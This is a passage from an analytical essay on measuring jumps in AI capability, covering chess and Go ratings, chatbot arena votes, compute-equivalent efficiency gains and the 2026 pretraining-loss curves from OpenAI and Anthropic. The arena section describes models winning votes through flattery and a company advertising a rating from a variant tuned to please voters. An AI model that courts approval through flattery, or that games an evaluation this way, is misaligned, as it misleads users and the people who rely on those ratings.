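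Cotra doubts that this would work completely. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that workers could do without understanding the whole might itself be a two-month task. Still, one of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need, so an easily divided project would count as short even if it took a lot of labour. A jump from weeks to years would be more convincing on work that people can't divide. Cotra's example is a mathematician who struggles with one conjecture for a year before making a breakthrough.

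## Using ratings from head-to-head contests

A fixed set of tasks eventually becomes too easy, but a game gets harder whenever the opponent improves. Decades of matches between chess programs and between Go programs have produced the longest rating records of any AI systems. More recently, people have rated chatbots similarly, by voting for one of two answers.

### From results to ratings

The best-known rating system is the one that Arpad Elo devised for chess. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

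E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If A leads by 400 points, its expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/10), or about 91%, which means odds of ten to one. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 100 gives 64%.

After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant. If K is 20, a favourite with a 400-point lead gains 1.8 points for a win and drops 18.2 for a loss. Researchers who already have all the results usually estimate all the ratings at once instead, choosing the values that best fit those results.

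The Bradley–Terry model uses strengths instead of ratings. A beats B with probability s_A ÷ (s_A + s_B), where s is a player's strength. The model is equivalent to Elo when s = 10^(R/400), where R is a player's Elo rating, so a player rated 400 points higher has ten times the strength.

Ed Felten's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (Princeton CITP, 2018) estimates that chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year, which is equivalent to their strength growing 33% a year. Felten prefers ratings to strength as a measure of skill, partly because the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide.

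### What a point measures

Ratings contain more information than a ranking because they give testable predictions. If A beats B by ten games to one, and B beats C by ten to one, the Elo formula predicts that A will beat C by 100 to one. A normal curve fitted to the same two results would predict about 260 to one. Telling the two curves apart would take hundreds of games between A and C, and most rating lists have few games between such unequal players. The rating scale's equal intervals therefore come from the choice of a logistic curve, as they do in the ECI.

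Rating gaps also depend on the contest. A player who wins 60% of single games is 70 points ahead. If each contest were the best of three games, the same player would win 65% of contests and be 106 points ahead, with no change in ability. A 100-point lead in Go therefore reflects a different amount of skill from a 100-point lead in chess, if the two can be compared at all.

A single rating also assumes that expected results depend only on the difference in ratings. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of ratings can predict all three results. If the three win rates are equal, A, B and C all get the same rating, and the formula wrongly predicts even games.

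*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports something like this in a tournament used to test Google DeepMind's AlphaGo. One stripped-down version of AlphaGo, which chose its moves without looking ahead, won only 8% of its games against the program Crazy Stone but all of the few it played against Zen, although Crazy Stone and Zen were rated just 41 points apart. The ratings implied that it would win about 11% of its games against Zen. A second stripped-down version beat the first in 70% of their games but lost most of its games to Zen. These results form a cycle among Zen and the two versions, though there were too few games to be sure of it.

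The zero point is another convention, and each group of players needs its own. *Truth From Zero?* (Regan, 2017) reports that the chess program Stockfish had a rating of 3,226 on one list and more than 3,400 on another. If ratings rise 50 points a year, switching from the first list to the second in the middle of a series would create a false jump equal to more than three years of progress. Ratings on a single list can drift too. As old programs retire, only a chain of intermediate players connects the newest programs to the oldest, and errors can build up along the chain.

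### Chess, where the record was smooth

The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated chess programs by having them play thousands of games on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the rating of the best program at the end of each year rose in a straight line from 1984 to 2018, with no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate.

The largest exception was a jump of four years in 2008. A new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead just as the association moved some programs to faster computers. The average program gained 120 points, and the jump was larger on this list by roughly that amount than on lists that kept the same hardware. At Felten's 50 points a year, subtracting 120 points would leave a jump of under two years.

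IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The match is the most famous event in computer chess, but it doesn't stand out in the ratings. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* gives 2006 as the year the best program's rating passed the best human's. Winning one match did not show that Deep Blue was the better player overall.

By 2017 chess programs were also running out of room to improve. Felten imagines a program that makes one mistake every two games, on average, and so plays half its games perfectly. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, the program draws at least those games against a perfect opponent. It therefore scores at least 25%, which means it is rated no more than about 200 points below that opponent. Regan estimates that perfect play would have a rating of 3,500 to 3,600.

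A ceiling on ratings limits how large a jump can be. If the best program has a rating of 3,400 and perfect play would rate 3,600, a perfect program would gain only 200 points, or four years of progress, so chess could no longer have a ten-year discontinuity on this scale. The ceiling is not quite fixed, since a player that set traps for weaker opponents might score more against them than one that only avoided mistakes.

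Draws compress the rating scale near the top. When DeepMind's AlphaZero played Stockfish in 2017, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Its score of 64% puts it 100 rating points ahead. Without the draws, its record would be 28 to nil, and the best-fitting rating gap would be infinite. Organisers of computer chess tournaments now often start games from positions that favour one side, which produces more wins but changes what the ratings measure.

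According to Regan, DeepMind's programs finished less than 700 rating points above the best humans in chess but more than 1,500 above them in Go and in shogi, or Japanese chess. Regan attributes the smaller lead in chess to the game's many draws, so the larger leads don't show that the programs were twice as good at Go and shogi.

### Go, where it was not

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil in October 2015. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues later rated that version and three successors, ending with AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself.

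Before AlphaGo, Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year. That is the estimate Paul Christiano gave in a 2021 discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky about how suddenly advanced AI might arrive. The 2015 edition of Crazy Stone, the strongest earlier program in DeepMind's first tournament, had a rating of 1,929. If we date it to October 2015 and keep the old rate at 200 points, the leads are as follows:

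| Program | Date | Rating | Discontinuity from previous record | Lead over old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 6.1 years | 6.1 years |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 2.6 years | 8.6 years |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 4.8 years | 13.4 years |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 0.9 years | 14.3 years |

None of the four records is a ten-year discontinuity on its own, but together they put Go programs 14 years ahead in two years. If DeepMind had kept the first three versions private, AlphaGo Zero would have easily passed AI Impacts' threshold. Anyone measuring jumps therefore has to decide whether to count each release separately or treat the whole project as one jump.

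Christiano got a smaller figure by starting from 2012. AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the program he used for that year, which is 16 years of progress in five, so it was 11 years ahead of the older trend. If Go programs had improved little between 2012 and 2015, his method is fairer, because some of AlphaGo's gain only caught up with that trend.

The old trend is uncertain as well. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, notes that early programs seldom played in tournaments and so had no ratings, so estimates for those years are informed guesses. In the discussion, Yudkowsky also worried that someone could choose a measure in hindsight that made AlphaGo seem predictable. Christiano had first measured the lead in "stones", steps of playing strength worth about 230 rating points each, and put it at five or six years. A few hours later he recalculated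 it in rating points and got roughly twice as long.

The top of the scale is hard to check. AlphaGo Zero's lead over Crazy Stone implies odds of more than 100 million to one, too long to test by playing. Even a match won by 100 games to nil, like the one between an early version of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Lee, shows only that the gap is probably more than 600 points. Estimates of larger gaps depend on chains of opponents, many of them other versions of AlphaGo. Christiano thought that ratings from self-play exaggerate differences at the top. But the ratings held up in one check, when AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11, close to the 87 to 13 expected from their ratings.

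### How much of the lead was hardware

Crazy Stone ran on 32 ordinary processors. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui used 1,202 of them and 176 graphics processors (GPUs), which are much faster at running neural networks. Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, with two seconds for each move instead of the tournament's five:

| AlphaGo's hardware | Rating | Lead over Crazy Stone, at 200 points a year |
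|---|---|---|
| 48 processors, 1 GPU | 2,181 | 1.3 years |
| 48 processors, 2 GPUs | 2,738 | 4.0 years |
| 48 processors, 8 GPUs | 2,890 | 4.8 years |
| 1,920 processors, 280 GPUs | 3,168 | 6.2 years |

Most of the first AlphaGo's lead disappears when it runs on one GPU, but about two-thirds remains when it runs on two. Crazy Stone's machine had no GPU, so neither setup is clearly the fair comparison, and the adjusted lead could be anywhere from one to four years.

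Hardware explains much less of the improvement that followed. AlphaGo Lee used 48 of Google's AI chips, while AlphaGo Zero used four and was rated 1,446 points higher. Christiano attributed at least two years of AlphaGo Zero's 11-year lead to the hardware it used during games. After allowing for this and for self-play, he first put the lead at seven to nine years, then settled on about ten as his best guess. His adjustment doesn't include the computing power used in training, when AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself.

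If we adjust AlphaGo Zero's lead for hardware, we should adjust the old trend too, or the software jump will look too small. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* lists faster processors among the reasons that Go programs had been improving since 1989. Suppose hardware had supplied half of the old 200 points a year, leaving 100 a year from better software. If we take 400 points off AlphaGo Zero's lead for hardware, the remaining 2,800 points equal 28 years of software progress at the old rate. That progress took five years, so AlphaGo Zero would be 23 years ahead of the software trend.

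### When people vote instead

People can compare chatbots head-to-head by judging their answers. On Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. A model rated 100 points above another gets about 64% of the votes between them, with ties counted as half.

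The ratings measure which answers voters prefer on the questions they happen to ask. If most of those questions are easy, a large gain in ability may barely show. Suppose a new model wins every vote on the hardest 5% of questions and splits the rest evenly with an older one. It gets 52.5% of the votes, a lead of only 17 rating points. If voters started asking only the hard questions, its lead would become enormous, although neither model had changed.

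Presentation can create a rating gap between equally accurate models. If 60% of voters prefer one model's longer and neater answers, that model leads by about 70 points. Voters may also reward confidence or flattery, especially when they can't check an answer. The site's operators have tried to correct for style by including the length and formatting of each answer in the statistical model. This helps, but some answers are longer because they are more complete, so the correction can also remove real differences in quality.

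Companies can raise a rating by testing many versions and publishing the best result. Suppose a company tests 20 equally good versions, and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest will be about 19 points too high on average. That is more than the new model in the earlier example gained by mastering the hardest questions. Before Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it tested many private versions on the site, and the rating it advertised belonged to a version tuned for conversation, not the one it released. Collecting new votes on the chosen version removes the inflation from luck, but not an advantage from tuning the model to please voters.

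### What would make a rating jump convincing

The best evidence comes from games that either side could win. Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, a result too one-sided to measure the gap well. Silver and colleagues therefore gave its opponents four free moves at the start, and AlphaGo still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone. A new system should also face several opponents that its developer didn't build, using the same hardware and time limits as the earlier record holders. If its lead is similar against all of them, a lucky match-up is an unlikely explanation.

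For chatbots, the equivalent is a fresh set of difficult questions and voters who can tell whether the answers are right. A jump that appears in those votes and remains after a correction for style probably reflects better answers, while one that appears only in votes on everyday questions may reflect a change in style.

Even a well-measured jump in rating applies only to the contest that produced it. AlphaGo's rating measured only how well it played Go. DeepMind provided better evidence of generality when it used much the same method to train AlphaZero, which mastered chess and shogi as well as Go.

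## Expressing capability as an amount of compute

Researchers can also measure a system by how much compute older methods would have needed to match it, instead of rating it against opponents. Developers can count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), and using more of this training compute usually produces a better model. If an old method would have needed ten times as much compute to match a new model, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 10.

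### A curve that moves to the left

A graph can show capability on the vertical axis and training compute on the horizontal axis, where each step is a tenfold increase. The old method is a line that rises to the right, and a better method moves the whole line to the left. The horizontal distance between the two lines is the compute-equivalent gain, and the vertical distance is the extra capability the new method gives for the same compute.

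Epoch AI multiplies a model's training compute by this efficiency gain to get its effective compute. If a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, using a method six times as efficient as the best one from 2024, the model's effective compute is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP relative to 2024.

Compute has a true zero, and a compute-equivalent gain depends only on which models are equally capable, so rescaling the capability index doesn't change it. But the gain measures efficiency rather than capability. As Lewis notes in *General capability*, ten times the effective compute doesn't make a model ten times as capable.

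A jump measured in compute can also be converted to years. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A tenfold gain is therefore equivalent to log 10 ÷ log 5, or about 1.4, years of growth at that rate. Epoch AI estimates that the early reasoning models made a roughly tenfold gain on tests such as GPQA.

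That figure is too high as a measure of a discontinuity, because methods were already improving before reasoning models arrived. If better methods normally multiply effective compute by six each year, on top of the fivefold growth in compute, then effective compute was already growing by a factor of 30 a year. At that rate, the same tenfold gain is only eight months of progress, before subtracting the time that passed. So the size of the jump depends on how fast methods normally improve, which is hard to estimate.

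### Estimating the yearly gain

Ho and colleagues estimated it with the capability scores from their benchmark index. They assumed that

C = k log F + b

Suppose C = k log F + b, where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and log is the natural logarithm. The slope k is the capability gained per unit increase in log F, and b represents the quality of the method. If a newer method has a higher b, the older method needs exp(Δb ÷ k) times as much compute to reach the same capability, where Δb is the difference in b.

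To find k, the researchers needed models that differed in compute but not in method. They used three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and got an average k of 0.168. At that value, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 units of capability, or about nine points on the published ECI. They then calculated b for frontier models, excluding those trained on a larger model's outputs, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

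The answer is very sensitive to k. To see why, suppose that the frontier rises by 0.6 units a year while training compute grows fivefold, which is close to what the data show. If methods had stood still, compute would have had to grow by exp(0.6 ÷ k) to produce that rise. Dividing by the actual growth of five leaves the part that came from better methods:

| Family | k | Compute growth needed without better methods | Yearly gain from methods | Ho and colleagues' estimate (95% interval) |
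|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 20× | 4× | 4× (1 to 10) |
| Llama 1 | 0.18 | 28× | 5.6× | 5× (2 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 148× | 30× | 20× (7 to 50) |

Reducing k from 0.20 to 0.12 multiplies the answer by more than seven. With a smaller k, compute accounts for less of the progress and methods for more, and the old method needs more compute to make up each unit of capability. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it, so their overall range runs from 1 to 50 times a year.

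With that range, the tenfold gain from reasoning models could equal 5 to 17 months of progress. The yearly gain in capability at fixed compute, which is the vertical distance on the graph, is better known, with central estimates across the three families running only from 0.26 to 0.40 units. Anyone who reports a jump as a compute-equivalent gain should also give the gain in capability.

### Why the estimates disagree

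The best-known earlier estimate, from a 2024 paper by Ho and others, is that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. That paper covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that rates inferred from published models can be biased. If developers with better methods also tend to use more compute, researchers will attribute some of the gains from those methods to compute, and so overestimate k and underestimate the rate of progress in methods. If they tend to use less, the error goes the other way. Epoch AI accepts that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate. Its own best guess, which includes later stages of training, is now a tenfold fall each year, with an 80%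 range from 2 to 50 times.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) took a slightly different measure, the rate at which the least compute used to reach an old capability level had fallen. It fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the levels, but the rates for single levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. Rohin Shah, one of Ho's co-authors, argued that such a spread showed the method to be unreliable. Scher replied that even the lower results were mostly well above threefold, and Shah agreed that threefold was too low a rate for catch-up progress.

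Catching up can be much easier than advancing the frontier, because a developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one (the teacher), which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. This apparent gain of more than 30-fold leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation wouldn't help anyone build a better model than the teacher with the same total compute, so it shouldn't count as a jump at the frontier.

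Even at one date, models differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Between early 2023 and late 2024, progress shared by the whole field raised efficiency by a factor of 7.5. But some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others, and two models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40. If a new model looks ten times as efficient as its predecessor, the predecessor may simply have been inefficient. Mertens and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, the top scorer in the last period they studied, was relatively inefficient by OpenAI's standards.

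### Gains that grow with scale

So far the two lines on the graph have been parallel, so the gain is the same at every amount of compute. If the new line is steeper, the gain grows with compute. Suppose an old method has a k of 0.15, a new one has a k of 0.20, and they do equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP. The new method then does as well with 10²² FLOP as the old one does with 4.6 times as much. The gain is 22 times at 10²⁴ FLOP and 100 times at 10²⁶. If developers increase compute fivefold a year, the measured gain grows by 71% a year, even if nobody improves the method.

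Something like this seems to have happened with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers and small LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformers to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Most of the other changes the researchers tested gave less than a twofold gain each, at any scale.

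They then extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets and got a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from two changes: the switch to Transformers and a later correction to how developers divided compute between larger models and more data. At a budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be as little as 20-fold.

The choice of reference method matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever-larger Transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. These models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* questions this constant factor of two, citing studies that put the gain from mixtures of experts at a factor of 7 or 20 and found that it rises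 with compute. If those studies are right, efficiency also grows relative to ordinary Transformers, but still at a different rate than relative to LSTMs.

Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments supporting scale dependence stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so applying them to frontier models means extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude. It also notes that capabilities kept improving during a year when training compute grew little, which better data would explain more easily than scale dependence would. Better data could also explain much of the longer record. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and the two designs don't look different enough to account for that.

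Still, it is risky to treat better methods and more compute as interchangeable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) does so in its model, but acknowledges that this works only if gains are the same at every scale, and calls for estimates at several scales. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that spending on compute leads to better algorithms. Under either assumption, a sudden increase in compute could be mistaken for a jump in the quality of methods. To avoid this, evaluators should compare the new method with a named older one at a stated amount of compute, preferably close to what the new model used.

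### Levels the old method cannot reach

The calculation also assumes that the old method would eventually match the new model. Suppose instead that the old method levels off at 100 points, and that each tenfold increase in compute halves the remaining distance. If an old model scores 90, a new model trained with the same compute has a gain of 10 if it scores 95 and about 2,100 if it scores 99. At 100 the gain is infinite, because no amount of compute would get the old method there. The time-horizon scale has a similar jump at the final step to unlimited tasks.

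Epoch AI met this problem in its early work on image recognition. Its *Revisiting algorithmic progress* reports that estimates of the pace of progress could differ by about a factor of ten between easy and difficult thresholds, since early models might need arbitrary amounts of compute to match the best later ones. For some abilities, no amount of compute would be enough for the old method. A text-only model, for example, cannot examine a photograph, however long it is trained. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists the ability to handle images and sound among the advances that can't really be expressed as efficiency.

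Efficiency can also rise steadily with no progress at the frontier. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes a case in which a score of 50% takes less compute to reach every year while the best achievable score stays at 75%.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to economic models of AI research that similarly let quantity substitute for quality. If every researcher is worth some number of units, enough first-year students would do better research than a leading scientist, which Tadepalli finds implausible. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of compute. In its simulations, neither kind of progress can make up for a lack of the other, and uncertainty about efficiency matters more than all the other inputs combined.

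### Later training and thinking time

Much recent progress has come from training after pretraining and from letting models reason longer before they answer. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues tried to express improvements made after pretraining as equivalent increases in training compute. They roughly estimated that most techniques were equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. Those estimates predate reasoning models, and there is still too little public data on how much compute companies use for training after pretraining to work out a trend.

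The gain from later training may also depend on scale. Forethought thinks this is likely for reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to a correct answer. A small model that almost never succeeds gives the process little to strengthen. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the gain changes with compute for pretraining, but no experiment has yet done so for later training.

Thinking time is harder to include in this measure because it uses compute on every answer. Suppose model A takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train and 10¹³ FLOP for each answer. Model B gets the same scores with a tenth of the training compute, but uses ten times as much compute for each answer. If we count only training compute, B is a tenfold gain over A. If we count both, B's total compute is about a fifth of A's over ten billion answers, but about five times A's over a trillion.

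A model's score also depends on how much computation the tester lets it use per task. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that agents need more computation to solve tasks that take people longer. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and can hide a model's improvement on them. Testers often raise the limit until the score stops improving, but METR pointed out in a 2026 note that this gives no definite result if the score never levels off. Anyone claiming that a new model is worth ten times the training compute of an old one should therefore state how much computation each model could use per task, and whether the gain remains when both have the same limit.

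## Using prediction loss as the unit

Developers spend compute on pretraining to make a model better at predicting text, so they can also measure the prediction error, called the pretraining loss, instead of the compute. A base model, which has finished pretraining but had no later training, reads text it has not seen before. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is low if the model assigned high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next.

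### From probabilities to bits

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the loss calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.1, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.02. The negative natural logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91. Their average, 2.30, is the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity. The perplexity is e^2.30, or 10, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words.

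A better model might give the same words probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.08. Its perplexity is 5 and its loss is 1.61. The loss is lower by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which is one bit per word.

Bits look like a natural unit because a good predictor can also be used to compress text, by giving short codes to likely words and long codes to unlikely ones. The three words take about ten bits to store with the first model and about seven with the second. A bit means the same for every model, and adding a new model cannot change an older one's loss. The scale also has a true zero, where a model predicts every token correctly and with certainty.

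Loss per token is hard to compare across models because they divide text into tokens differently. If one model splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens than another, its loss per token will be 11% higher even if its total loss in bits is the same. Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* covers a related measure, bits per byte, which avoids this problem because the number of bytes in a text doesn't depend on the model.

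A loss of zero is also impossible to reach. Nobody could be certain from "I really like" that the next word is "chocolate". Every kind of text has an irreducible loss that even a perfect predictor could not get below, and its value is usually unknown.

### OpenAI's curve

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of text, and therefore proposes perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers. Developers could agree on perplexity limits and promise not to cross each one until they could better understand and monitor their models.

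OpenAI measures its models' loss on the company's own code. This code is not public, so a model is unlikely to have memorised it from the internet. The notes in *GPT 4.5* quote OpenAI staff joking that "a model is its monorepo loss". A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports losses of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model OpenAI had not released. If these losses are averages per token, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 47% with Astra.

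It is hard to tell from such a change in loss what a model will be able to do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 has the same weakness, because there is no established way to convert a loss into a list of abilities.

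The curve steepens sharply. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected lines to it, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR, which published the analysis, later gave a range of 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend.

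At the new rate, loss fell by 0.117 in the nine months to mid-November. The same drop would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate, so OpenAI was 4.6 years ahead of its earlier trend. On the ECI, the record from the same month was only about five months early.

### Testing the break

A smooth rescaling cannot remove this break. The slopes on either side would still differ by a factor of 7.1 if OpenAI had published perplexities instead of their logarithms.

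The most relevant rescaling measures loss from its floor. Researchers usually assume that

L = E + A ÷ F^α

Here L is the loss, E is the irreducible loss, F is the effective compute used in pretraining, and A and α are constants. Taking logarithms gives ln(L − E) = ln A − α ln F. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, ln(L − E) falls in a straight line, while the loss itself falls more and more slowly as it approaches E. A loss curve that gets steeper is therefore more surprising than it would be if the loss were expected to fall in a straight line.

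Nobody outside OpenAI knows the floor for its code, but it must be below 0.68 if Pachocki's forecast is possible. The table shows results for three guesses. The arithmetic is a rough check that does not come from METR, though it uses METR's two slopes. It assumes that the second line ends at Astra's 0.761 in mid-November 2026. The lines then meet at 0.878 in February, and the first starts at 0.950 in late 2022.

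| Assumed floor | Yearly fall in ln(L − E) before February 2026 | Yearly fall after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.036 | 0.302 | 8.4 |
| 0.50 | 0.053 | 0.494 | 9.3 |
| 0.65 | 0.084 | 0.960 | 11.4 |

The ratio rises with the irreducible loss, because the same fall in loss removes a larger share of the reducible loss. Allowing for irreducible loss therefore makes the acceleration larger.

The choice of models has a bigger effect, in the other direction. METR's fit includes models that did not set a record. GPT-4.5 reached 0.876 in February 2025, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same more than a year later. If we count only records, as AI Impacts did, loss fell by 0.114 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5. That is 0.039 or 0.051 a year, depending on whether we date GPT-3.5 to March or November 2022. Loss fell by another 0.115 in the 1.7 years from GPT-4.5 to Astra, which would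 have taken 2.3 to 3 years at the earlier rate. If we treat the 2026 models as one step, the discontinuity is only 6 to 15 months.

Both calculations are legitimate. METR's fit shows that OpenAI's pretraining sped up sharply in 2026, and the calculation with records shows that much of the gain made up for a long period in which the best loss had not improved.

### Four explanations

AI systems may have sped up the research, though the best evidence for this comes from another company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR thinks that AI doing research probably caused most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace. But METR warns in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

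Anthropic's speed-up may also have a less dramatic explanation. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the ECI's acceleration in 2024 was an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Each company may simply have sped up once, when it began training reasoning models on a large scale. In any case, doubling the pace of research would not by itself make loss fall seven times as fast.

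Another explanation is that OpenAI had a backlog of pretraining improvements. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research. OpenAI had reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining during those years. GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud, and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. gw considers this the default explanation and thinks METR should have included it.

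The curve fits this account well. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The floor calculation also supports the account. If effective compute in OpenAI's pretraining grew 30-fold per year after the break, roughly the rate that Epoch AI's figures imply for the field, then a ratio of 9.3 means it grew only about 44% per year before the break. That would be very slow for a leading company, so the years before 2026 look at least as unusual as 2026.

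More compute could have produced a similar curve. gw suggests that by the time OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, it had far more hardware than its earlier runs had used, and that it then scaled up quickly. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute, but OpenAI has not published its compute figures. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often much less. So a company can reach the frontier without enormous training runs, but that does not show how OpenAI did it.

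Finally, the measurements may be misleading. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible, since OpenAI admits it tested on a small amount of text. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures account for this change.

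A change of tokenizer in 2024 could have hidden earlier progress, though it could not have caused a steep fall in 2026. Suppose the new tokens were 5% longer, so the same code contained 5% fewer of them. Measured per old token, every loss from GPT-4o onwards would be 5% lower. The earlier slope would be about 0.036 a year instead of 0.022, and the ratio would fall from 7.1 to about 4.

### Anthropic's curve as a check

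Anthropic published its own losses on 4 December, but they are only a partial check because the company used its own models and test data. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) notes that people can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their values. Even the slopes are in different units, so it is more useful to compare each company's later pace with its own earlier pace.

The prediction loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, a rate of 0.022 a year if we date Fable 5.2 to 9 November, as Epoch AI does, or 0.031 a year if we date it to September, as 机器之心 does. Released models alone therefore show a modest acceleration at most. An unreleased model from November had a loss of 0.225, and ending the series there raises the recent rate to 0.043 a year.

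But that comparison mixes two kinds of date. Internal models are dated from when they first exist, and released models from when customers can use them. Anthropic already had an internal model with a loss of 0.238 in August, before it released Fable 5.2 with almost the same loss. Adding internal models only at the end of a series dates recent progress earlier and can make it look faster. Loss fell rapidly across the three internal models, from 0.238 to 0.225 in three months, but three points are too few to establish a trend. According to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's.

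### Data that would separate the explanations

OpenAI could settle some of these questions by retesting its old and new models. It could measure their loss per byte on several kinds of text, all written after the newest model finished training. If the break disappeared, that would mean the tokenizer or the original test data had caused it.

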